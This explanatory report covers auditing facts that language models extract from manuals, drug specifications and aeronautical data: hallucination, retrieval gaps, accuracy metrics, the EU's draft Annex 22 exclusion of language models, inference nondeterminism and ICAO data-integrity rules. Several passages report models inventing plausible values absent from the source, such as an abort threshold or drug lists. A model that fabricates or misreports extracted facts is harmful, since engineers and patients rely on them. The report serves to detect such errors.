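# Tracing and verifying facts that language models extract from safety-critical technical documents

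## What an auditor needs to know about an extracted fact

Engineers, hospitals and regulators now use language models to read text as well as produce it. One common use is extraction, in which a model turns the passages of a document into separate facts or database entries that people can search, compare or feed into other software. Some of these documents govern work on which lives depend. A maintenance manual specifies how tight a bolt must be, a hospital guideline sets a dose, and a standard for offshore platforms assigns a duty to a particular person. The approved, current edition that people must follow is called the authoritative document. An extracted fact is worth having only if the auditor, the person responsible for checking it, can show that it agrees with that edition.

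An invented example is enough to bring out the difficulty. A maintenance manual contains two sentences: "Torque the bolts to 40 Nm. Do not exceed 45 Nm." (Torque is twisting force, which mechanics measure in newton-metres, or Nm.) A model reads the page and fills in a database:

| Part | Quantity | Value | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolts | Target torque | 40 Nm | Edition 7, page 112, line 4 |
| Bolts | Maximum torque | 45 Nm | Edition 7, page 112, line 5 |

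The last column holds the anchor, the stored pointer from a fact to a place in a document. Both entries are correct, but incorrect ones would look just like them, with the same columns and units and an equally neat pointer.

### How a model arrives at "45"

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a number. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text, and the process repeats. This choice can involve chance, in which case the system is not repeatable, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs.

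The probabilities come from training. *PretrainRL* (2026) explains that developers adjust the model to minimise the sum of −log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) over a very large body of text, where xᵢ is the token that actually came next. The sum is small when the model gives those tokens high probabilities. The formula has no term for truth or sources.

If a model's output so far reads "Maximum torque:" and the manual's page is in the input, the model might give "45" a probability of 0.97 and "40" and "50" most of the rest. Without the page, the model will still produce a number, because some number nearly always followed those words in its training text. The output looks the same in both cases. An early error can also spread, because each new token depends on the ones before it. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes this as a snowball effect. If the model writes "Minimum" instead of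 "Maximum", whatever follows will tend to fit the wrong label.

Output that the source does not support is called hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces it to two causes, one of which is statistical. The paper proves that a model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate when used to sort valid statements from invalid ones, and some facts follow no pattern that would help with the sorting. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model fresh from that training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. A torque limit is not quite as arbitrary as a birthday, but nobody can work it out from the wording around it.

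The other cause is how developers grade models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing never scores worse than abstaining, and tuning a model to such tests trains it to guess. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each test and deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

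### What a supplied document changes

The obvious remedy is to give the model the document. When the collection is too large for that, engineers use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches the collection and gives the model the passages it finds along with the question. Immordino, Vaiuso and Righi (2026) built such a system for European drone rules, described in *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance*. They split the rules by hand into chunks, one per article or guidance entry. A small model converted each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that lies close to the vectors of passages with similar content. The system converts a user's question into a vector too, fetches the nearest chunks, combines them with the results of an ordinary word search, and instructs the language model to answer only from those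 passages.

Retrieval helps an auditor because the answer can cite a passage, and a new edition can replace an old one in the collection without anybody retraining the model. But Immordino and colleagues point out that retrieval errors remain a dominant failure in such systems, and that a missed rule leads directly to incomplete guidance. In the torque example, splitting the text between the two sentences could leave the limit in a chunk that the search never returns. The model would then report 40 Nm, correctly, but omit the maximum. Iyengar, Tiselska and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Building Trust in the Skies* that retrieved text may be unverified and pass its own errors along.

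A model's training text still influences its output even when the input includes the right page. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) distinguishes errors about the world from errors about the supplied text, and notes that a document may conflict with what a model learned in training. If nearly every manual in the training text gave 50 Nm for bolts of this kind, the model still gives "50" some probability even though the page has "45". An auditor judges a statement only against the supplied text, so a statement that is true of bolts in general but absent from this manual is still a hallucination.

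Models differ widely in how often they invent answers that are not in the documents. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, generated documents from a database of known facts and asked 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download, about things the documents did not contain. With about 32,000 tokens of documents, the best model invented an answer 1.19% of the time and the median model about 25%. At 200,000 tokens, all 11 models tested did so at least 10% of the time. In the shorter test, Llama 3.1 70B answered about 90% of the ordinary single-document questions correctly but invented answers to 53% of the unanswerable ones, so accuracy on answerable questions is poor evidence that a model will decline to answer unanswerable ones.

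That last sentence applies mainly to older models. Newer commercial models do much better on a similar test. In *HALC-Bench*, Dilmegani asked 204 questions about a figure missing from a long document. Claude Fable 5, running as an agent, avoided fabrication every time, compared with 98.1% of the time for GPT-5.5 and 81.4% for Claude Opus 4.8. With a well-chosen model, invented figures are becoming the rarer problem, and an auditor should worry more about errors in which the extracted number does appear in the document.

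### Four questions, five errors

An auditor checking the torque database needs to answer four questions: whether the source is the right document, in the edition now in force; whether the anchor leads to the right place; whether the passage, correctly read, establishes the fact (this is called support); and whether anything is missing. A provenance record, which lists where a fact came from and every step that produced it, helps with checking the edition and the anchor. To check support and completeness, a person or a program has to read the text.

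| Error | What the database holds | Question that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | "Lubricate the bolts first", anchored to line 4 | Does the passage support the fact? |
| Alteration | Target torque 45 Nm, anchored to line 5 | Does the passage support the fact? |
| Wrong anchor | Maximum torque 45 Nm, anchored to page 121 | Does the anchor lead to the right place? |
| Omission | Target torque 40 Nm, and no maximum | Is anything missing? |
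| Superseded source | Maximum torque 45 Nm from edition 7, although edition 8 lowered it to 42 Nm | Is this the right document and edition? |

When models invent details in technical work, they tend to invent what is usual. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) describes tests in which models queried hospital records and got back medication lists that the query had cut short. Some models filled the gap with drugs that doctors commonly give for the diagnosis. Adding lubrication to an entry about a bolt would be the same kind of invention. Mechanics often lubricate bolts, so the entry would not seem odd, but lubrication changes how tight the bolt ends up at a given torque.

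Alteration is harder to spot because the number may well be on the page. The closest real parallel to the torque example is in *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), where two models read Chinese test records for satellite solar arrays and filled in 76 fields. The records limit the structure's response to shaking to 65 g, where g is the acceleration of gravity. In all five versions of the input, one of the models, Qwen-plus, also entered 65 g as the abort threshold, the level at which the test must stop. The records give no abort threshold, and the measurement files put the abort lines at 81.83 g and 129.69 g. Wu and colleagues call the reading plausible because the records mention emergency stops. When they asked for a supporting quotation with every value, the error disappeared in three of the five versions. In the other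 two, a simple string match failed to catch it because the quoted sentence contains "65 g".

An extracted fact can be correct even if the system points to the wrong place in the document. *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 extraction systems on 100 synthetic documents. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3 out of 100 on the values themselves, but 72.2 when a value counted only if the system had also pointed to the right place. Part of that gap comes from calculated values, whose evidence is spread over several pages. If a correct entry about bolts wrongly cites page 121, an auditor who finds nothing about bolts there must either search the manual or throw out the entry.

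When a model omits part of a fact, it tends to omit the qualifying clause. *GUIDE* (2026), a system for turning company documents into rules, produced 3,896 rules from 115 documents with a hallucination rate of 3.2% and coverage of 82.6%. It sent more than a quarter of its output to human reviewers, mostly because a rule had captured the main case and missed the edge conditions. "Do not exceed 45 Nm" is a condition of this kind. Stronger models also omit information. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro invented nothing in 75 answers about cancer research papers but left out information that the human experts had included. Checking the entries afterwards does not fix omissions, because a filter cannot recover a fact that the model never proposed, as *ArticleMiner* (2026) notes of its own validation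 step.

An error from a superseded source is even harder to catch, because every local check succeeds. One document that Zhang and colleagues generated is a fund's list of holdings with three later amendments. Under a note on page 2, an amendment marked as a restatement replaces the earlier tables in full. A system that misses the note takes a holding's value from page 5, 181,170, when the valid figure is 164,865 on page 32. The same oversight leads to wrong values in 308 of the document's 3,986 fields. Each wrong value has a real anchor and a passage that fully supports it. Revisions to a maintenance manual can replace earlier content in the same way.

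### Counting the errors

Researchers measure extraction quality by precision and recall. Precision is the share of extracted facts that are correct, and recall is the share of the facts in the source that the system extracted correctly.

Say the manual's page contains ten facts and the model returns nine entries. Eight are right. One has an altered value, and one fact, the 45 Nm limit, is absent. Precision is 8/9, or 89%, and recall is 8/10, or 80%. The altered entry hurts both numbers, being a false entry and also a failure to deliver the true one; Wu and colleagues score it in that way. F1 combines the two numbers into one:

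F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This equals twice the number of correct entries, divided by the number of entries returned plus the number of facts in the source, which here is 16/19, or 84%.

It is easy to raise precision or recall at the expense of the other. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) notes that a model that refuses every question gets a perfect score for avoiding fabrication. At the other extreme, in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), GPT-5.5 recovered 99.5% of the expected results from research articles but added 2.7 extra entries for each expected one. Many of the extras may be true but unrequested. If all of them counted as errors, precision would be about 27%.

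A system can also have a high average F1 and still make errors in many documents. In *ExtractBench Pro*, GPT-6 Astra averaged an F1 of 96.3 but got only 59 of the 100 documents entirely right. Claude Opus 5.5 got the most entirely right, with 61. These documents are harder than ordinary work because Zhang and colleagues, whose company sells one of the tested products, selected tasks that pilot systems failed. But even on easier material, a small error rate can still produce errors in a long manual, because there are many facts to extract. F1 also gives a torque limit the same weight as a part number.

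### A false entry and a missing one

If a document gives a maximum torque of 45 Nm but the extracted entry lists 54 Nm, a mechanic who relies on the entry may tighten a stubborn bolt to 50 Nm and overstress it. An auditor can catch the error by following the entry's anchor to the source sentence.

If the maximum is missing, the same mechanic reads "target torque 40 Nm", tightens the bolt to 40 Nm, and has done the job properly. The omission becomes dangerous when the mechanic needs to know the limit, for example when a bolt still feels loose at 40 Nm and a colleague suggests another quarter-turn. Nothing on the screen warns against it. An auditor who samples database entries can't find this omission, because the missing maximum has no entry. The auditor can find it only by starting with the manual and checking whether its facts are in the database.

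It also matters whether a false value is too high or too low. Wu and colleagues planted errors in their satellite data to see how they affected later calculations. Engineers weaken the shaking at frequencies where the structure would exceed its limit, so lowering the limit from 65 g to 56 g only made the weakened band 16% wider than necessary. A misplaced decimal point, which raised the limit to 650 g, left the structure unprotected at some frequencies where it would exceed its true limit. Omitting one of the three directions of shaking reduced the safety bound's coverage to 58% of the critical measurement channels.

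Wu and colleagues hold that a plausible wrong value matters more than a missing one, because it can pass unnoticed into a decision. That is right for their database, which has 76 fixed fields, so a program can detect a missing value as an empty field. They also built a checker that blanks any value its quotation doesn't support, although 53 of the 61 values it blanked were correct. When a model simply lists whatever facts it finds, a missing fact leaves no empty field, so it is the missing fact that goes unnoticed. A designer can partly fix this by giving every target torque a compulsory field for its maximum. That would catch the missing 45 Nm, but not a missing footnote on the same page that restricts the bolts to a single use, unless the designer had planned for that too.

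## The European draft rule against language models in critical medicine manufacturing

Drug factories that supply the European Union follow a guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), and inspectors check that they comply. In July 2025, regulators published Annex 22, a draft addition to the guide on artificial intelligence. Because language models are unreliable, the draft says manufacturers should not use them in any "critical" application, meaning one with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

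Extraction could come under the rule if, for example, a language model copies a time limit from a process specification into the master production record, the template that operators follow for every batch. Suppose the specification contains the sentence "Filter the solution within 24 hours of mixing." If the model enters 48 hours instead, any bacteria in the solution get an extra day to grow. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) reports that, in a similar case in April 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a warning letter with a separate subsection on AI after AI-generated specifications and master production records went into use without adequate review by the quality unit.

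If the model only helped a trainer find old procedures for a course, the draft would probably permit it, as long as qualified staff took responsibility for the output. Many uses fall between these two cases. The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) objected in its formal comments that the draft never defines "direct impact", and that companies may therefore treat too much of their work as critical.

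### What the clauses require

Inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote the six-page *Annex 22* with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), whose members include regulators far outside Europe. It applies only to models that are static, meaning they don't change during use, and deterministic, meaning identical inputs give identical outputs. The exclusion of language models comes immediately afterwards and begins "Following the above", which presents the exclusion as a consequence of those two conditions.

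The other clauses apply to the models the draft permits. They still matter for language models because they list the evidence inspectors expect before trusting a model's output.

| Clause | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 2.2 | The manufacturer reviews the documentation of training and testing, even for a model it bought |
| 4.2, 4.3 | An expert sets the pass mark before testing, at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces |
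| 5.3 | Test data carry answers that experts or measurements have verified |
| 6.1–6.5 | Nobody has used the test data for development or training |
| 8.1, 8.2 | Testers record which features of the input led to each decision, and someone reviews them |
| 9.1, 9.2 | The system logs a confidence score, and very uncertain cases may come out as "undecided" |
| 10.1, 10.2 | The manufacturer assesses every change for retesting and can detect unauthorised changes |
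| 3.3, 10.5 | Where the manufacturer has tested a model less, it monitors the people who act on the output and keeps records of their reviews |

Several of the draft rule's clauses suit extraction well. Clause 4.1 includes precision and F1 among its example metrics, and a manufacturer could calculate both by having two experts list every limit in a hundred specifications and scoring the model against that list. Clause 4.3 is harder to meet because it requires the manufacturer to know how often its own staff currently copy a limit wrongly, and Drapeau observes that most organisations have never measured this.

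Under clauses 3.3 and 10.5, a manufacturer may test a model less thoroughly if it treats the human operator as part of the process, with defined responsibilities, training and monitored performance. For critical work, this can mean that a person checks every output.

### Where a language model falls short

A factory that trains a camera system on its own photographs can keep some of them out of training and use them as independent test data. The buyer of a language model cannot do this, because the developer trained it on a vast body of text that the buyer cannot inspect. If that text included the test specification or a close copy, the model may produce "24 hours" from memory and be scored as if it had extracted the answer from the document. Drapeau concludes that the independence of the test data cannot be proved.

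A model may have memorised older documents during training, but clause 6.1 accepts test data that the manufacturer captured after training ended. A factory could test a model on specifications written after the model's release, or alter the limits in older ones so that a remembered value would be wrong. Both methods test whether the model is reading the page, but neither gives strict proof, because new specifications tend to repeat standard wording.

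Feature attribution is a worse fit. The draft suggests two techniques, SHAP and LIME. LIME fits a simple model to the system's behavior around a single decision. SHAP divides a score among the input's features by averaging how much each one adds over every order in which they could be added. Suppose a camera system gives a vial a rejection score of 0.1 for no defect, 0.7 for a particle, 0.2 for a scratch and 0.9 for both. The particle adds 0.6 when it comes first and 0.7 when it comes second, so its share is 0.65. The scratch adds 0.1 or 0.2, so its share is 0.15. The shares add up to 0.8, the difference between a clean vial and one with both defects. An inspector can see from them that the system reacts mostly to particles.

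With n features there are 2ⁿ combinations, so a page of 1,000 tokens has 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Software can therefore only approximate the shares, and it has to do so again for each output token. Even a perfect calculation would show only that the words "24 hours" influenced the entry, not that the sentence sets a limit for this particular solution.

Asking the model for its reasons doesn't solve the problem either. Drapeau points out that the explanation is more model output and may not describe the computation that produced the answer. He adds that a plausible explanation can be worse than none if it creates confidence that the evidence doesn't justify. An anchor works better for extracted facts because a reader can compare an entry with its source sentence without knowing how the model arrived at it.

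The confidence clause is hard to apply to language models because their probabilities describe the next piece of text, not whether an extracted fact is correct. A model may split its probability between "24" and "twenty-four", which lowers the score even though both give the same limit. It may also give a score of 0.99 to a misread "48". Only measurement on the documents in question can show whether entries with high scores are more likely to be correct.

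### Why the same question gets different answers

The draft bases its exclusion of language models on the requirement for identical outputs. Whether a language model can meet that requirement depends on how software picks each token.

The model gives every possible token i a score zᵢ, and software turns the scores into probabilities with a setting called temperature, T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

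For example, at T = 1 a model might give the hold time as "24" with a probability of 97%, "48" with 2% and "12" with 1%. Raising T to 2 flattens the distribution and reduces the probability of "24" to about 80%. Lowering T to 0.5 raises it to 99.95%. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score. In a thousand runs, about thirty would give a wrong hold time at T = 1, and none should at T = 0.

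A temperature of zero removes chance, but the scores can still vary. Computers store most fractions as rounded binary numbers, so the result of an addition can depend on its order. In the usual 64-bit format, 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6, but (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 because 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly too high.

Language models often run in 16-bit formats, where rounding is much coarser. With three significant digits, for example, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000 because each 4 is lost in rounding, while 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010.

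Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces the variation between runs to batch size, the number of requests that a server handles together. Batches are larger when the server is busier, and the software adds numbers in a different order depending on the batch size. The paper rejects the common explanation that variation in language models arises because the many processor cores on a graphics chip finish their work at unpredictable times. Repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data a thousand times gave identical results.

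*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a chip with two processors adds a, b, c and d. If one request is waiting, each processor adds two of the numbers, and the result is (a + b) + (c + d). If four requests are waiting, each processor takes whole requests and adds the numbers in sequence, ((a + b) + c) + d. The rounding for the same question therefore changes with the number of other requests waiting.

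These differences are tiny, and they change a token only when two candidates are almost tied. If "24" has a probability of 97% and "48" has 2%, their scores differ by about 3.9, far more than ordinary rounding differences. But once one token changes, the model continues from different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a server with changing batches. The two outputs for each request usually matched for hundreds of tokens. After the first difference, most pairs diverged almost immediately and stayed different.

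### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers had Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight had "New York City".

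Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. This difference would fail a requirement for identical output, although an auditor checking Feynman's birthplace would accept either. For extraction, the useful measure is how often the extracted value changes. In short entries copied from clear text, that should happen much less often than changes in wording.

The lab then changed the software so that it always added numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The change slowed the software. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

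According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the developers of SGLang, a popular program for running models, have since reduced the overhead of producing repeatable output to about 34%. The overhead can be much higher under other conditions. Gond and colleagues found that adding one request that needed repeatable output to ten ordinary ones cut the server's speed by more than half, from a possible 931 tokens per second to 415. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74%.

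Gond and colleagues therefore let the server generate text at full speed and then recalculate recent tokens in batches of a fixed size. If a token differs, the server goes back to the last one that matched and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no correction. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone and fill later batches with dummy entries to keep their size constant. This was 15% to 324% faster than the approach that fixes the order of addition everywhere. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the batch size.

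The speed penalty matters little to a drug factory, which may need to process only a few hundred specifications and can do so overnight. A greater concern is whether "deterministic" settings actually produce repeatable results. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the repeatable modes of SGLang and vLLM, another widely used program. With one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode gave identical scores in every comparison. With another, Gemma 3 4B, one configuration of the same mode gave identical scores in 193 of 296 comparisons when the batch changed. When the server divided a long prompt into pieces of different sizes, none of the 90 comparisons matched. Servers often divide long prompts, such as those that contain a whole manual.

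A mismatch in the scores doesn't necessarily change the text, so these figures overstate the practical problem. Qin and colleagues also built a server whose scores matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they formally proved that scheduling and batching cannot affect those scores. The server is slower than the standard software but faster than vLLM's repeatable mode.

Even a proof like this holds only for a fixed setup. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes of hardware, software version and number format, which could alter the arithmetic. The provenance record for an extracted fact therefore needs to include the chip and software as well as the model, so that the extraction can be repeated later.

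The draft's reason for excluding language models is out of date as a claim about what is technically possible. A manufacturer can download an open-weight model, freeze it and run it on a server that gives the same output each time for the same input. That system is static and deterministic, but the draft excludes language models by name, so it still rules this system out.

### When the vendor changes the model

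Most companies send requests to a model run by a vendor, which may replace the model, its hidden instructions, its safety filters or the servers at any time. Drapeau argues that this makes clauses 10.1 and 10.2 hard to meet, since a manufacturer cannot assess a change it does not know about.

Some evidence suggests that behaviour shifts in this way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews several studies. In one, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks. In another, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under a model name that the vendor can redirect to newer versions, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

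Vendors also offer model versions with a date in the name, which are supposed to stay fixed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a test run on one such version, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June. An effect that averaged 1.18 on the study's scale in May was exactly zero in all eight June runs. The paper calls an unannounced update the only plausible explanation. Only the vendor could confirm this, but random variation is unlikely to produce eight zeros in a row.

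*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) offers a less convincing case. A database function generated by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper suggests that the vendor made an unannounced change to its infrastructure, but ordinary variation between two runs could also have caused the failure.

A company that downloads a model avoids the problem. It can compute the file's checksum, a short code that changes if the file does, and check before every extraction that the checksum hasn't changed. But it must choose from the open-weight models, which lag some months behind the best commercial ones. Roig's tests showed that open-weight models also differ widely in how often they invent answers.

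### Repeatable and wrong

A more basic objection from critics of the draft is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Suppose a page specifies 24 hours, but most specifications in the model's training text allowed 48, so the model gives "48" a probability of 60% and "24" a probability of 40%. At a temperature of 1, five runs would produce conflicting answers about nine times out of ten, which would alert a reviewer. At a temperature of zero, on a perfectly repeatable server, all five would give 48, so the draft's condition would remove the warning without correcting the error.

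Human reviewers can miss an error that a tool makes consistently. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client's tool that classified deviations, the incidents in which production departs from procedure. The quality team approved every classification, and each one looked reasonable. When Bhandari and the client sorted several months of results by site, they found that the tool had rated every deviation at a packaging site as medium or low risk, although some should have been rated high. The developers had trained the model on data from a sterile manufacturing site, and it gave low scores to reports that lacked words such as "sterile".

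The client found the problem by comparing many outputs. Reviewing every output, as clause 10.5 can require, had not helped, and making this tool deterministic would not have helped either. The client afterwards required a formal assessment before anyone used the tool at a new site. Comparing many outputs would also work for extraction. If a model keeps entering 48 hours for one type of solution, a reviewer who sees the entries one by one may accept them all, while a table of hold times by product could show the pattern.

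GMP has always allowed for variation. Drapeau points out that manufacturers validate biological tests whose results differ from run to run, and that they rely on people who may reach different conclusions on different days. They control this variation through training, procedures, limits and assigning responsibility to named people. He proposes treating language models the same way, by qualifying a specific person for a specific task with a specific version of a system and reassessing the qualification if any of these changes. He would test reviewers with planted errors, for example by checking whether they notice an altered fact under realistic time pressure.

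ISPE wants the rules to depend on the level of risk, and argues that dividing uses into critical and non-critical is too crude. It notes that international guidance on quality risk management, whose latest revision EMA led, already rejects such binary thinking. ISPE would allow generative models in critical work if manufacturers evaluated them rigorously and could justify their use. It also opposes routine review of every output, and suggests that automatic monitoring could flag unusual results for an expert. This would save labour, but a wrong hold time of 48 hours would not look unusual, so the monitoring would have to compare it with the specification to catch the error.

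The FDA has already taken a different approach. Its January 2025 draft guidance, as Drapeau describes it, proposes a seven-step assessment of whether a model is credible for one defined use. ISPE recommends that EMA adopt a graduated system of this kind.

### The case for the rule

The draft does not justify its scope. Under "Reasons for changes" it states only that the annex is new. But there is a good argument for requiring repeatable output, based on what a test can prove.

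If a deterministic system copies a limit correctly from a specification once, it will do so every time as long as nothing changes, so one test run per document is enough. If a system makes an error on a document in 1% of runs, a tester needs 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. For 500 specifications, that is about 150,000 runs, and someone has to compare all the results with the correct values.

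Repeatability also helps in investigating errors. If a production record lists 48 hours instead of the correct 24, an investigator can run the same extraction again. If the error recurs, they can change the input piece by piece until they find the cause. If the second run gives 24, the investigator has only a log of the error and no way to reproduce it.

The comparison with human workers is also weaker than it looks, because a manufacturer knows much more about an operator it trained than about a language model. Drapeau himself considers varying output only part of the problem. A manufacturer may also be unable to inspect the model's training data, trust its confidence scores, reconstruct why it produced an output or find out when the vendor has changed it. He accepts that reviewers must catch errors they cannot easily see, and that people tend to trust automated output too much.

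These arguments justify strict conditions more than a ban on a whole type of model. The first two support a requirement for repeatable output, which a frozen model on the manufacturer's own server can satisfy. Drapeau's concerns about vendors apply mainly to hosted models. Either kind of model can still produce a wrong limit that looks exactly like a correct one, so a manufacturer that wants to rely on human review would have to show how many of these errors its reviewers catch.

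### Where the draft stands

The consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments. At a meeting in February 2026, industry associations asked regulators to allow language models in critical applications under a "robust risk-based framework". According to EMA's notes (2026), regulators had no position on the request and were still listening. At the time, EMA expected to publish the final text by the end of 2026.

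By May the drafters were reconsidering the scope. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's inspectors' group, said in an interview for *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (O'Connell, 2026) that the drafting group had to decide whether the text could move away from the distinction between deterministic and probabilistic models and consider a model's impact and the ways to reduce its risks.

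EMA held a workshop on this question on 30 June and 1 July 2026. Industry experts spoke on the first day, and the drafting group reviewed their contributions in private on the second. On the workshop page, *Good manufacturing practice*, EMA asked how reliably guardrails, meaning technical controls on a model's output, can detect fabricated data, and what evidence would prove it. It asked how such controls could stay effective when a vendor updates the model, and how a manufacturer could preserve independent audits of a cloud service. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough. EMA expects the workshop to produce a report.

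The timetable has slipped since February. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting on 16 June, give early 2027 as the publication date. Drapeau notes that the inspectors were due, under their work plan, to send the final text to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026. Annex 22 was still a consultation draft on 4 November, when Pharmaceutical Online published Bhandari's article, and its exclusion of language models was unchanged.

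## Aeronautical data: how a fact is kept intact from its originator to the cockpit

Drug regulators are still deciding how to treat facts that a language model extracts. Aviation has older rules for a related problem, which is how to keep a recorded fact unchanged. An airliner's navigation computer holds a database of runway positions, obstacle heights and routes. The crew cannot measure where a runway begins, so they depend on coordinates that a surveyor may have recorded years earlier and that several organisations have since copied.

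The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, covers how aeronautical data is kept intact in two documents. *Aeronautical Information Services* (2018), known as Annex 15, contains the standards that member states agree to follow. *Aeronautical Information Management* (2018), known as PANS-AIM, contains the detailed procedures. The latest amendments to both took effect in November 2025.

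In the European Union, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/373* (2017) makes similar requirements law. An amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/469* (2020), introduced its current rules on data quality, which closely follow ICAO's. A recital on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, names the 2018 edition of Annex 15 as their basis, and the aviation safety agency EASA took the catalogue of data items from ICAO's. The older EU rules defined data quality as accuracy, resolution and integrity. The current ones add traceability, timeliness and format, according to the *Index to data origination related requirements*.

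### From the surveyor to the aircraft

A runway threshold is where the part of a runway usable for landing begins. A surveyor measures its latitude and longitude for the airport, which sends them to the national aeronautical information service. That service checks and publishes them. A commercial data company then combines them with data from other countries and builds the database that airlines load into their aircraft.

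ICAO's integrity rules cover the chain as far as the organisation that receives the data from the national service. Later users remain responsible for checking what they receive. For data processing, ICAO refers to DO-200B, an industry standard published by RTCA in the US and, as ED-76A, by EUROCAE in Europe.

ICAO requires a record of every organisation that originates, transmits or manipulates aeronautical data, what it did, and when. The data must stay traceable for as long as they are in use. If a pilot finds that a runway threshold is 40 metres from its published position, an investigator can use the records to find the step where the error was introduced and warn everyone who received the wrong position.

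A national service may publish data that fall short of the quality requirements, with a flag. In paper publications, ICAO recommends an asterisk after a coordinate that is not accurate enough. Avinor's *Data quality requirements*, a page for users of Norway's data, links to a spreadsheet of items that fail the EU requirements or predate them. EUROCONTROL's *Data Quality, a major objective in EAD* describes a similar flag in a database that merges data from many countries and depends directly on the quality of each country's data. If a language model extracts a coordinate without its asterisk, the warning about accuracy is lost even when every digit is correctly copied.

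ICAO also has rules for missing information. If a national publication has nothing under a standard heading, it should state either that the facility does not exist or that the information is unavailable. In the main digital data set, a property that does not apply is explicitly marked "not applicable". A printed publication includes a checklist with the current date of every page. The torque database has no such conventions, so a blank maximum could mean that the manual gives none or that the model missed it.

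### The integrity classes and their old numbers

ICAO defines integrity narrowly, as the degree of assurance that a value has not been lost or altered since its origination or an authorised change. This definition doesn't cover whether the original value was correct, so a runway threshold position that the surveyor measured wrongly can still have perfect integrity.

ICAO sorts data into three classes by how likely a corrupted value is to put a flight severely at risk. An earlier edition of Annex 15, ICAO's *Aeronautical Information Services* (2004), also gave each class a number and a checksum length.

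| Class | Probability that corrupted data severely endanger a flight | Integrity level in 2004 | Checksum in 2004 | Duty today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Very low | 1 in 10³ | 16 bits, recommended | Avoid corruption during processing |
| Essential | Low | 1 in 10⁵ | 24 bits | Ensure that no corruption occurs at any stage, with extra measures as needed |
| Critical | High | 1 in 10⁸ | 32 bits | Ensure that no corruption occurs at any stage, with additional assurance processes |

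The current Annex 15 and PANS-AIM keep the three classes but define them only in words, without the earlier numbers. The change probably dates from 2013, when an amendment revised the integrity classifications. A passage from that year's edition, quoted by ANAC, Brazil's civil aviation agency, already states the duties without figures. Anyone who cites "one error in 100 million" as the requirement for critical data is therefore relying on a superseded edition.

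### What a checksum proves

A simple checksum is the remainder after division by a fixed number. Suppose an airport sends a runway elevation of 364 feet. Dividing 364 by 97 leaves a remainder of 73, so the airport sends both 364 and 73. If the elevation arrives as 346, the receiver gets a remainder of 55 and detects the error. The check would miss an error that changed the elevation to 461, because 461 also leaves a remainder of 73.

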